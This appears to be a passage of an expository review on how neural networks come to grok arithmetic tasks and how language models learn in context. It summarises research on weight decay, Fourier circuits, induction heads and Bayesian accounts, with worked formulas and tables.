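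Gradient descent can keep changing a network after it gets every training example right. The usual classification loss depends on the network's confidence as well as on whether its answers are right, so it can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100 percent. Weight decay, if engineers use it, also keeps shrinking the parameters. Grokking was therefore an anomaly in the way X-rays were, because it violated an expectation built into ordinary practice. An engineer who stopped training when the test loss rose would never have seen it.

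### Structured representations

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, offered an explanation in May 2022. They studied a simple network that learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each symbol. To add two symbols, it adds their vectors and passes the result to a second part, the decoder, which gives the answer. Such a network can generalize as follows:

1. The training data include 6 + 8 = 14, so the decoder learns to answer 14 when it receives the vectors for 6 and 8 added together.
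2. Suppose that the vectors for 5 and 9 add up to the same total. The decoder then answers 14 for 5 + 9 as well, even if it never trained on that problem.
3. If the vectors are evenly spaced along a line, this works for every sum.

Training can produce this arrangement. If the data include both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, the two pairs of vectors must have the same total, as long as the decoder never gives the same answer for different totals. Each such pair of problems adds an equation the vectors must satisfy, and with enough equations, only evenly spaced vectors satisfy them all. The numbers 0 to 9 give 55 different addition problems, ignoring order, and Liu and colleagues calculated that this should happen once the training data include about 40 percent of them, or 22. Real networks had a threshold at about the same percentage. The theory also correctly predicted that more data would shorten the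 delay, but its predicted times were only roughly right.

They then varied the learning rates and weight decay. Grokking appeared at settings between those where the network generalized promptly and those where it only memorized. They concluded that grokking seems to come from badly chosen settings, and they were able to remove it. In a transformer, dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, cut the time to generalize to under 1,000 steps and eliminated the delay.

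### The size of the weights

In October 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark proposed in *Omnigrok* a cause of grokking that did not depend on arithmetic. They argued that solutions that generalize have a moderate weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), while solutions that only fit the training data exist at any larger norm. A network that starts with large weights quickly finds a nearby solution that only fits the training data, and it generalizes only when something slowly shrinks the weights.

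To test this, they trained a small network to match the outputs of another network with the same design. When they doubled the usual starting weights, the network did not generalize without weight decay, generalized late with a little, and generalized sooner with more. The time to reach 95 percent test accuracy was inversely proportional to weight decay, while the time to fit the training data did not change. When they halved the starting weights, the network generalized quickly regardless of weight decay.

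This could explain why people rarely see grokking, since engineers normally start networks with fairly small weights. Grokking on arithmetic needed a further explanation, because it occurs even with the usual starting weights. Liu and colleagues suggested that a network with well-arranged vectors for the numbers needs much smaller weights than one with random vectors. Weights of normal size would then be too large for the solution the network eventually finds. When the researchers held the norm at a small fixed value, grokking almost disappeared.

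### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a network's weights to find out exactly what it had learned. Their one-layer transformer added numbers modulo 113 and trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. After grokking, it added a and b in this way:

1. It places each number on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113 for the number a, and represents it by the sine and cosine of that angle. The whole number k is a frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
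2. It adds the two angles, using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and the matching one for sines. Going past a full turn has the same effect as starting again at 0 after 112.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the right answer and smaller for all others.
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

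With only one frequency, the right answer would score barely higher than the best-scoring wrong answer. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, but at k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores 1.4.

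Nanda and colleagues checked this by editing the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70 percent. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between the weights and sine waves, because it shows that the network relies almost entirely on these frequencies.

They could follow the algorithm's growth during training. The network memorized its data in the first 1,400 steps. It built the Fourier algorithm between then and step 9,400, although its training and test losses stayed almost flat. The test loss dropped suddenly only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. The sudden improvement people had noticed therefore came near the end of a long, gradual change. Nanda and colleagues still could not predict when it would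 come, and their measures apply only to this task.

Later work found that not all networks add in quite the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that transformers used three to eight frequencies, whereas a simpler type of network used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. Multiplication seemed harder to explain, because networks that had learned it appeared to use every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they appeared to do so because they had been analysed with the wrong mathematical tool.

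Modulo a prime number, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding exponents, and once researchers sort the numbers by exponent, the network's method for multiplication looks like the one for addition. Power and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that, for a network, the two operations differ only in how the symbols are named. No one used this fact to decode the weights until June 2026.

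### Circuit efficiency and its predictions

Nanda and colleagues showed what replaced the memorized solution, and Varma and colleagues tried to explain why it was replaced. In their theory, the network learns two circuits, or internal mechanisms for calculating answers, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Both get every training example right, but the generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with a smaller weight norm, so weight decay favours it. The network memorizes first only because it learns the memorizing circuit faster.

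A simulation of this used two fixed tables of answers, one correct for all problems and one correct only for the training problems, and gradient descent adjusted how strongly each was used. Grokking occurred when the table that was correct for all problems needed smaller weights to produce the same output but was slower to learn. If that table needed larger weights, test loss never fell, and if both tables were learned at the same speed, test loss fell immediately.

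The theory has a consequence that nobody had tested. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each added example, whereas a generalizing circuit already handles new examples and needs no more. Below some critical amount of data, memorizing should be the cheaper solution. Varma and colleagues drew four predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
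| More data makes memorizing less efficient but does not affect generalizing | Confirmed, with much variation between runs |
| A network that has grokked will lose its test accuracy if it trains further on too little data, with a sharp threshold | Confirmed, from 100 percent to almost zero |
| The strength of weight decay will not affect its final accuracy | Confirmed |
| Near the critical amount of data, some networks will generalize late and only partly | At least 6 of 200 runs |

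They called the loss of accuracy "ungrokking". Networks often forget old tasks when they train on new ones, but here the experimenters only removed examples. The theory also predicted roughly where the threshold would be, and similar thresholds appeared on other tasks. Partial generalization, or "semi-grokking", is weaker support because, as Varma and colleagues admit, their theory did not strictly imply it. A network might instead have settled entirely on one circuit. Even so, the theory is progressive by Lakatos's standard, because it predicted surprising behaviour that experiments then confirmed.

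Varma and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in their theory. It needs weight decay, but some networks grok without it. It also assumes that networks learn the generalizing circuit more slowly than the memorizing one, and they list the reason as an open question. The theory explains why a network eventually switches from memorizing to generalizing much better than it explains why the switch takes so long.

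### From nearly linear training to feature learning

A month later, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed a cause that does not require weight decay. While a network's parameters θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, its output f for an input x is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The components of ∇f(x; θ₀) act as fixed features of the input, and training only adjusts the weight on each one, as in a linear model. Researchers call this the lazy regime. Later the parameters may move far enough to change the features themselves, which researchers call the rich regime.

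Kumar and colleagues argue that a network groks when it fits the training data with its initial features and learns better ones afterwards. This requires initial features that suit the task poorly and training that begins in the lazy regime. There must also be enough data for the network to generalize eventually, but not so much that training and test loss fall together. They analyze a simple network mathematically and give evidence that the same transition can control grokking in one-layer transformers and in networks that recognize handwritten digits. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, notes that Kumar's group demonstrated grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, so it does not require the weight norm to shrink.

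### Grokking in linear models

Feature learning cannot be the general cause either, because models that cannot learn features also grok. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. They also induced grokking on arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs.

*To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. It describes earlier explanations as thoughtful but without complete proofs. A model with two parameters shows how the delay arises. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a right answer of 1. Gradient descent soon brings w₁ close to 1. Because x₂ is 0, the training loss does not depend on w₂, so if w₂ starts at 3, only weight decay reduces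 it, and does so slowly. While w₂ is still large, it spoils predictions for new examples in which x₂ is not zero but has no bearing on the right answer. In a model with more parameters than examples, many combinations of parameters likewise have no effect on the training loss, and only weight decay reduces them.

Linear models do not always grok. Leon reports that Das and colleagues (2026) studied a linear classifier whose boundary settles quickly in direction but slowly in offset. The classifier usually did not grok on ordinary test data. It did so only when many test examples lay so close to the boundary that a small late shift changed their predicted labels.

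### A simple model of the delay

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues derived a formula for the delay that describes w₂ almost exactly. Once the training loss is negligible, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (the step size) and λ the weight decay. If the norm is N₀ when the network has memorized its data, then after t more steps it is

N(t) = N₀(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ N₀e^(−ηλt)

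If the network generalizes when the norm has fallen to N₁, the delay is

t = ln(N₀/N₁)/(ηλ)

With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and a norm ratio of 3, the delay is ln(3)/0.001, or about 1,100 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay. Doubling the norm ratio to 6 adds only about 700 steps.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, claim to prove a law of the same form for networks that train with weight decay. Their law uses the ratio of squared norms, so a norm ratio of 3 contributes ln 9, which is twice ln 3. It also leaves a constant factor unspecified. In pure shrinkage the squared norm falls twice as fast as the norm, so the two formulas would agree. But Truong and colleagues measured a rate of only 1.41 times ηλ with AdamW, the training method they used. The table takes the constant as 1 and ηλ as 0.001. Its first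 and last rows use the smallest and largest ratios from their experiments.

| Norm ratio | Delay in the simple model (steps) | Delay with the measured rate (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1,010 | 1,430 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1,560 |
| 5.3 | 1,670 | 2,380 |

In 293 training runs, the delay varied with weight decay, learning rate and norm ratio much as the law predicts. A method based on the law forecasts the delay at the moment of memorization, with an average error of 34.6 percent. This helps in deciding how long to keep training, but the theory behind it is less secure than the word "law" suggests. The proof treats the network as almost linear near a memorized solution, which formally requires a width far above 2,000 units, and the experiments used a width of 128. Truong and colleagues respond that the norm still shrank almost perfectly exponentially.

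The simple formula also fails badly for the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which used the same learning rate and weight decay as the example. That network had memorized its data by step 1,400 and generalized around step 10,000, a delay of about 8,600 steps. Shrinkage alone would take that long only if the norm fell by a factor of more than 5,000. The formula probably fails because it ignores the training loss. When smaller weights raise the loss, gradient descent pushes them back up, so the norm can fall only as fast as the network learns to fit the data with smaller weights.

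### Delays without weight decay

If weight decay is zero, the formula gives an infinite delay, yet Power and colleagues used no weight decay to train the division network, their most dramatic example. The *Omnigrok* experiments on molecules also produced grokking without it, and *To Grok Grokking* cites Gromov (2023) for the same result in two-layer networks on modular arithmetic. But Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers grokked only with weight decay or some other precaution against overfitting. These findings are compatible because the networks and training methods differed, but they show that grokking does not always require weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent tends toward efficient circuits even without weight decay, though less strongly.

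Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model in which the delay has a different source. Each example has a right answer of +1 or −1. One input, the signal, equals the right answer multiplied by a small number ε, and all the others are random noise. The model multiplies the signal by two parameters, u and v, and each noise input by one parameter. The noise parameters adjust quickly, and if there are nearly as many of them as training examples, they can fit most of the training data by chance. The contribution of the signal, θ = εuv, grows more slowly. Without weight decay it approximately follows

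dθ/dt = 2εqθ(1 − θ)

where q is the share of the variation in the training answers that the noise cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, q is about 0.1. Growth is slow because ε and q are small, and because θ itself is small at first. Halving ε roughly doubles the delay, and weight decay plays no part in it.

Weight decay can even prevent generalization in this model. It lowers the final value of θ from 1 to 1 − λ/(εq), or to zero if that is negative. With ε = 0.01, q = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the final value is zero, so the model never learns the signal. When Gning and Dohmatob made the signal ten times stronger, the model grokked at every weight decay value they show. They conclude that similar learning curves can have different causes, so the curves alone are poor evidence for any explanation.

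### Conflicting accounts

Leon reviewed the explanations in August 2026 and wrote that "a unified explanation of grokking has not been proposed yet". He suggested that some of the explanations describe the same process at different levels. For example, a network could build a Fourier circuit as its weight norm falls and its features change. This is plausible for modular addition, where researchers have observed all three.

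Some accounts disagree more directly. Leon reports that Rubin and colleagues (2024) interpret grokking as a first-order phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing. Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that ran the random-label experiment, found no barrier of the kind a strict first-order transition would require.

Results also conflict on sparse parity, a task in which a network must work out whether a few hidden inputs among many contain an odd or even number of ones. Truong and colleagues found no delay in any of 15 runs and count this as a success for their law, because the norm did not fall. But Merrill and colleagues (2023) found grokking on sparse parity, and Leon uses the task as a standard test. Different settings probably explain the conflict, but a general theory would have to predict which settings produce a delay.

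Manir and Rupa (2026) compared networks of different types and depths on modular addition under matched training conditions. By Leon's account, matching the conditions greatly reduced the apparent difference between transformers and simpler networks. Extra depth could help or hurt, depending on whether training remained stable. With too little weight decay the networks only memorized, and with too much they could not form the representation they needed. This supports the explanations based on weight norm, but only for networks that train with weight decay on one task. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) also argues against a universal law based on architecture. In its small transformers, grokking reorganized a circuit already spread across the network rather than switching from one component to another.

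*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) accepts that weight norm and grokking are correlated, but considers the causal relationship unclear. New explanations keep appearing, such as the one in the title of *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026). That paper also reviews older candidates, including "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss that Thilak and colleagues linked to grokking in 2022. Varma and colleagues saw no slingshots in most of their experiments, so slingshots can't be necessary for grokking.

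### Grokking outside small experiments

Researchers have produced grokking on ordinary kinds of data, but usually by changing the training. For handwritten digits, the *Omnigrok* experiments used 1,000 training images instead of 60,000 and started with enlarged weights. For film reviews, they used 1,000 examples and starting weights six times the usual size. The network then fitted the training data within 100 steps and began to generalize at around 1,000. For molecular properties, they used 200 examples and starting weights three times the usual size, and test loss fell sharply at around 10,000 steps. With the usual starting weights, the delay disappeared in all three cases. This mechanism also could not produce grokking on the full set of film reviews, because training and test loss then depended on the weight norm in much the same way.

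These experiments show that grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. They also suggest that engineers rarely see it because they normally use more data and smaller starting weights. In arithmetic, a network with a poor representation has accuracy no better than chance, but Liu and colleagues estimate that for handwritten digits a poor representation only reduces accuracy from 100 to 95 percent. A delayed improvement on digits would therefore be small and easy to miss.

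Varma and colleagues expect circuits, efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic training too. But unlike the small networks, a large language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and these would develop at different times. It also does not reach perfect accuracy on its training data. A sharp jump in overall performance long after a perfect fit is therefore unlikely, although something similar could happen for one narrow skill without showing in the overall loss.

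The best evidence for grokking's wider relevance is indirect. Lee and colleagues (2024) attributed delayed generalization to the slowly changing part of each parameter's gradient and amplified that part. Leon reports that this greatly shortened the delay in modular multiplication and also improved training on images, language and graphs. But a method can speed up training for many reasons, so the improvement does not show that those networks would otherwise have grokked. Leon suggests that his own methods might help large language models generalize sooner, but he tested them only on two small benchmarks.

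### Kind and lag

Researchers' explanations of grokking, though incomplete, stay within existing theory. They use gradient descent, weight decay, trigonometry and linear algebra, and they required giving up only the assumption that a network has finished learning once it fits its training data. The closest parallel is Clairaut's work on the Moon, in which he kept Newton's law and found that the terms he had neglected were large. Researchers studying grokking likewise kept the mathematics of training and found that the changes after memorization were large. But Clairaut settled the matter with one calculation that others could check against observations, while no single calculation yet gives the delay between memorization and generalization for an arbitrary network.

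The lag depends on what one wants explained:

| Question | Date of an answer | Time since January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Why does more weight decay shorten the delay? | October 2022 | 9 months |
| How does a small transformer add? | January 2023 | 1 year |
| Can anyone prove that a simple model groks? | January 2026 | 4 years |
| How does a small transformer multiply? | June 2026 | 4 years 5 months |
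| When will a network grok, in general? | No agreed answer by October 2026 | 4 years 9 months so far |

These are dates of publication, and researchers may take longer to accept an answer. The starting date is also uncertain, since Varma and colleagues date the discovery to 2021. The last question may have no single answer. In ridge regression, the model generalizes only after weight decay has slowly shrunk the parameters that the training data leave undetermined. A weak signal causes the delay in Gning and Dohmatob's model, and late feature learning causes it in the networks of Kumar and colleagues. Grokking may simply be the learning curve of any model that fits its training data by a fast process and generalizes by a slow one.

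## In-context learning

Unlike grokking, which happens during training, in-context learning happens after it. A language model does a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) drew wide attention to this ability with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, trained to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. To test GPT-3 on a task, they gave it a prompt, an input text that usually contained some solved examples and ended with an unsolved one, and GPT-3 continued the text. The usual method at the time was to fine-tune a model, that is, to train it further on thousands of examples of each task.

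In one test, GPT-3 had to remove symbols inserted between the letters of a word. The prompt contained 100 solved examples such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession" and ended with a new word and an equals sign. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on this task and four similar ones:

| Task | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
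| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Restore a word whose letters someone has rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Reverse a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

GPT-3 also solved 80.2 percent of three-digit additions when the prompt included examples. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of these problems and found only 17, so the model had probably not memorized the answers. A version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, examples raised GPT-3's score from 64.3 to 71.2 percent, which matched or beat fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. But GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether two sentences used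 a word in the same way.

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned these tasks from the prompt or recognized tasks it had already learned in training. They suspected the answer varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but the word puzzles are so artificial that they are unlikely to appear in ordinary text.

### Why the result was unexpected

No theorem ruled out in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls it surprising because nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to learn from examples, and because a prompt made of unrelated examples looks quite different from ordinary text.

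Researchers also had a more general reason to doubt that a text predictor would become an all-purpose learner. Wilson describes a long tradition of building a specialized model for each kind of problem. Its supporters often cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible data set. The theorems are correct, but real data sets have far more structure than ones chosen at random from all possible data sets, so a single method can do well on many real problems. In-context learning was therefore unexpected, like X-rays and grokking, but it broke no established law.

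Some researchers expected in-context learning. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, specifically to learn simple functions from examples without changing their weights. OpenAI's GPT-2 showed a weak form of the ability in 2019 after training only on text, but it answered just 4 percent of the questions in one standard test correctly. Brown and colleagues reasoned that larger models would do better, because the loss of language models had fallen smoothly as they grew, and they built GPT-3 to test this. It was still surprising how many different tasks one model could learn in context.

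### How attention works

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that relies on an operation called attention. Earlier recurrent networks had to compress everything they had read into a fixed-size list of numbers. Ott (2025) explains in *Context Collapse* that attention removes this bottleneck by giving each position in the text direct access to the others. In a model that predicts the next token, each position can use only itself and earlier positions.

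The network represents each token as a vector. From each vector, an attention head calculates three more: a query, a key and a value. The head then works as follows:

1. It compares the current token's query q with each available key kᵢ by taking their dot product, q · kᵢ, which is large when the two vectors point the same way.
2. It divides each result by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, and turns the results into positive weights aᵢ that add up to 1. This step, called softmax, makes each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the score.
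3. It outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ aᵢvᵢ.

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 after the division, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output comes mostly from the first. The parameters that produce the queries, keys and values stay fixed after training, but the weights aᵢ depend on the text. The same network can therefore process a new input differently depending on the examples before it. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each.

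### Inferring the task from the examples

Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning through the structure of ordinary documents. A short biography typically gives a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the kind of document from the text so far. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. A prompt can use the same ability. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

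In the language of probability, an ideal predictor averages over the possible concepts:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Bayes' rule updates the last term with each example. Suppose that the predictor starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the prompt is about nationality, and that each example is four times as probable if it is. The odds then quadruple with each example:

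| Examples | Odds | Probability of the right concept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 to 99 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 to 99 | 14 |
| 3 | 64 to 99 | 39 |
| 4 | 256 to 99 | 72 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 99 | 91 |

No parameter has to change for this to happen. The predictor only has to be good at predicting documents with hidden concepts.

Prompts do not read like ordinary documents. In a real biography, an occupation would follow "German", not another person's name. These breaks between examples can count as evidence for the wrong concept. If each example favours the right concept by a factor of four and each break favours a wrong one by a factor of two, the odds of the right concept only double with each example. If the breaks favour the wrong concept by more than a factor of four, the predictor settles on it. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictor's answers become the best possible as examples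 accumulate, if each example carries more information about the concept than the breaks take away. They also prove that longer examples reduce the error even when this condition fails, because the inputs themselves carry information about the task.

They tested the theory on small networks trained on artificial documents with hidden concepts. In-context learning depended on the hidden concepts in the data, and its accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones. It appeared in both transformers and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, so attention is not strictly necessary for it. Larger networks did better in context even when they were no better at predicting the training documents. The theory cannot explain this because it assumes a perfect fit to the training data and ignores the network's size and design. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*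 (2024) lists another open problem, which is how a model acquires its concepts from the training text.

### Gradient descent without changing the parameters

In 2022 two groups, led by Ekin Akyürek and Johannes von Oswald, proposed that a transformer can carry out a learning algorithm as it processes a prompt. They studied linear regression, where each example consists of an input vector xᵢ and a number yᵢ, and the task is to predict the number for a new input x. The link to attention takes a few lines of algebra:

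1. A linear model predicts w · x, and its loss on the examples is ½ Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)².
2. If the weights w start at zero, the gradient of the loss is −Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ.
3. The prediction for the new input is then η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

Linear attention is attention without softmax, and it outputs Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q). If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are the numbers ηyᵢ and the query is the new input x, this output equals the prediction in step 3. A linear attention layer can therefore give the result of a training step on the examples in the prompt without changing its own parameters.

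Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2 × (first number) + 3 × (second number), and the prompt gives two examples: (1, 0) with answer 2 and (0, 1) with answer 3. For the new input (1, 1) and a step size of 1, the formula gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5, which is correct.

One step is not always enough. If the second example is (1, 1) with the answer 5 and the new input is (0, 1), the formula gives 2 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 5, but the rule gives 3. The formula is wrong here because the two example inputs overlap. More steps reduce the error, and with a step size of 0.5, ten steps give 2.85. Least squares corrects for the overlap at once by replacing the values 2 and 5 with −1 and 3, so the same sum gives −1 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3.

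Ott summarizes evidence that trained networks do something like this. Akyürek and colleagues found that the outputs of transformers trained on regression prompts closely matched those of gradient descent and ridge regression. Von Oswald and colleagues found that such transformers approximate gradient descent and can learn better versions of it. Ahn and colleagues proved that the best single layer of linear attention takes one gradient step, multiplied by a fixed correction learned from the typical inputs of its training tasks.

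The correction can be more complicated than a change of step size. Ott studied a linear transformer with two layers that share weights, on tasks with two-dimensional inputs. With fewer than 15 examples in the prompt, the best correction only rescales the gradient, but with 15 or more it also rotates the gradient. "Gradient descent" therefore describes what these networks do only loosely, even on the simplest tasks.

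This explanation is compatible with the one by Xie and colleagues. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that the hidden variable can be the style of a text or the weights of a regression task. If the weights and the random noise in the answers both follow bell curves, the Bayesian prediction is the same as that of ridge regression. Bayes' rule then specifies the right answer, and gradient descent is one way to calculate it.

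### Induction heads

Researchers at Anthropic looked for the mechanism inside transformers that train on text. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued that much of in-context learning comes from induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern by copying. If a text contains "Vera Rubin" and later "Vera" again, an induction head predicts "Rubin". Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, describe how two layers do this:

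1. In the first layer, a head at "Rubin" attends to the token just before it, so the vector for "Rubin" now also contains information about "Vera".
2. In the second layer, a head at the later "Vera" attends to positions that contain information about an earlier "Vera", and finds "Rubin".
3. The head copies "Rubin" to the output.

One layer is not enough, because before the first step nothing in the vector for "Rubin" connects it to "Vera".

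The main evidence from large models is that induction heads form abruptly early in training, at the same moment that the training loss drops sharply and the model gets better at using earlier text. This timing suggests that the heads cause the improvement, but something else could have changed at that point and caused both. Olsson and colleagues had stronger evidence for small models, where they could alter or remove the heads, and they described their evidence for larger models as correlational. Literal copying also can't explain GPT-3's answer about Marie Curie, since "Polish" doesn't appear in the prompt. Explaining that answer with induction heads requires heads that match and continue patterns more loosely.

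Recent theories explain when induction heads should appear. Muşat and colleagues studied a simplified two-layer transformer that has to find the label paired with an item earlier in its input. They proved that if all its weights start at zero and it trains on perfectly average data, its parameters can move in only 19 independent directions, whatever the network's size. In experiments, only three of these directions mattered, one for each step of the mechanism, and a network restricted to those three learned slightly faster. In this restricted network, the training time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length.

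In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed only the first step, in which each position copies information from the one before it. With ordinary softmax attention, the loss dropped suddenly once the network had about 300 training sequences. Their theory explains the drop as a competition between two patterns of attention, one spread evenly over the text and one focused on the previous token. Both are stable near the threshold, and the network jumps from one to the other. With linear attention, the focused pattern developed gradually.

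That difference matters for the regression results because many of the proofs about gradient descent assume linear attention. A simplification that preserves what a trained network computes may change how the network learns to compute it.

### Random labels in the prompt

In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues tested whether the examples in a prompt need to be correct. In classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, they replaced the examples' correct labels with random ones, and accuracy fell only slightly. According to Ott, the wider finding is that the format of a prompt often matters more than whether its examples are correct.

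It is hard to see how a model that learns these tasks by gradient descent could do this, because if the labels yᵢ are random, the sum Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x) is mostly noise. An induction head that finds a similar review and copies its label would also often be wrong.

The Bayesian account does better because even a prompt with random labels shows what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and how to write the answer, and the model may have learned in training how to recognize a positive review. But incorrect labels should also count as evidence against the usual task, and the theory doesn't specify how much. Nobody knows what concepts a large language model has or what probability it assigns to each, so a theorist can choose both afterwards to fit the result.

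The result also doesn't extend to every task. Examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 8 to 67 percent on a task that required removing symbols, even though the instructions alone already specified the task. The models had probably learned Min's tasks in training and only needed to recognize them, as Brown and colleagues had suggested for translation.

### The number of training tasks

Allan Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that how a network learns in context depends on how many tasks it trained on. They trained transformers on linear regression prompts built from a fixed set of M weight vectors, each defining one task. A network could approach a new prompt in two ways.

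It could assume that the prompt comes from one of the M training tasks. The ideal method is then to average the M weight vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. If Eⱼ is the total squared error of the vector wⱼ on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, the average is

w = Σ wⱼe^(−Eⱼ/2σ²) / Σ e^(−Eⱼ/2σ²)

Researchers call this the memorizing strategy. A network could instead use the generalizing strategy, which allows for any weight vector and uses ridge regression. This strategy also works on tasks the network has never seen.

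The transformers memorized when trained on few tasks but generalized above a threshold number of tasks. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that memorizing was still the best strategy for the training data above that threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training simply produces the ideal Bayesian predictor for the training data. That predictor would fit the data perfectly, so it would always memorize and do badly on new tasks. The network generalizes here because its fit is imperfect. Carroll and colleagues later found that with an intermediate number of tasks, a transformer first generalizes and then switches to memorizing as training continues, the reverse of grokking.

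Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues offered an explanation of both results in 2025. They treat the choice of strategy as a rational trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In outline, the network memorizes when

(amount of training) × (accuracy advantage of memorizing) > (extra complexity of memorizing)

Each added task makes the memorizing strategy more complex, because the network has to store another weight vector. It also makes memorizing less advantageous, because a large set of tasks covers the possibilities almost as well as an unlimited one. The network therefore generalizes above some number of tasks. But more training increases the left side of the inequality, so a network near the threshold can generalize at first and memorize later. A model based on this trade-off closely predicted the outputs of small transformers throughout training. Wilson uses the same kind of preference for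 simplicity to explain why large networks generalize. The researchers had to supply the two candidate strategies, which is possible only for tasks simple enough that someone can write down the ideal solutions.

The measurements behind these results were also in some doubt. Researchers usually identify a network's strategy by comparing its predictions with those of each ideal predictor, but Aswadi and colleagues show that this can mislead. Suppose a prompt reveals only that two weights add up to 1. One predictor might assume that both weights are near 0.5, and another that one weight is 1 and the other 0, without knowing which. Both predict an average difference of 0 between the weights, although under the second predictor's assumption the difference must be either 1 or −1.

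Aswadi and colleagues instead had the trained network continue a prompt many times and estimated the hidden task from each completed sequence. The distribution of these estimates shows the probability the network assigns to each possible task. As a simple check, they trained a transformer on sequences of zeros and ones in which the share of ones could be anything from 0 to 1, then gave it 32 symbols, 5 of them ones. The estimates closely followed the distribution given by Bayes' rule, whose average is 6/34, or about 18 percent. The method also reproduced the threshold in the number of tasks and the later switch to memorizing, so these effects are probably not artifacts of the usual measurement method.

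### From small experiments to language models

Most of this work uses small networks trained only on prompts for one family of tasks. GPT-3 trained on ordinary text, where few documents consist of solved examples followed by an unsolved one. Experiments that train a transformer to learn regression in context show how such learning is possible, but they don't show that language models use the same method or why text prediction would produce it.

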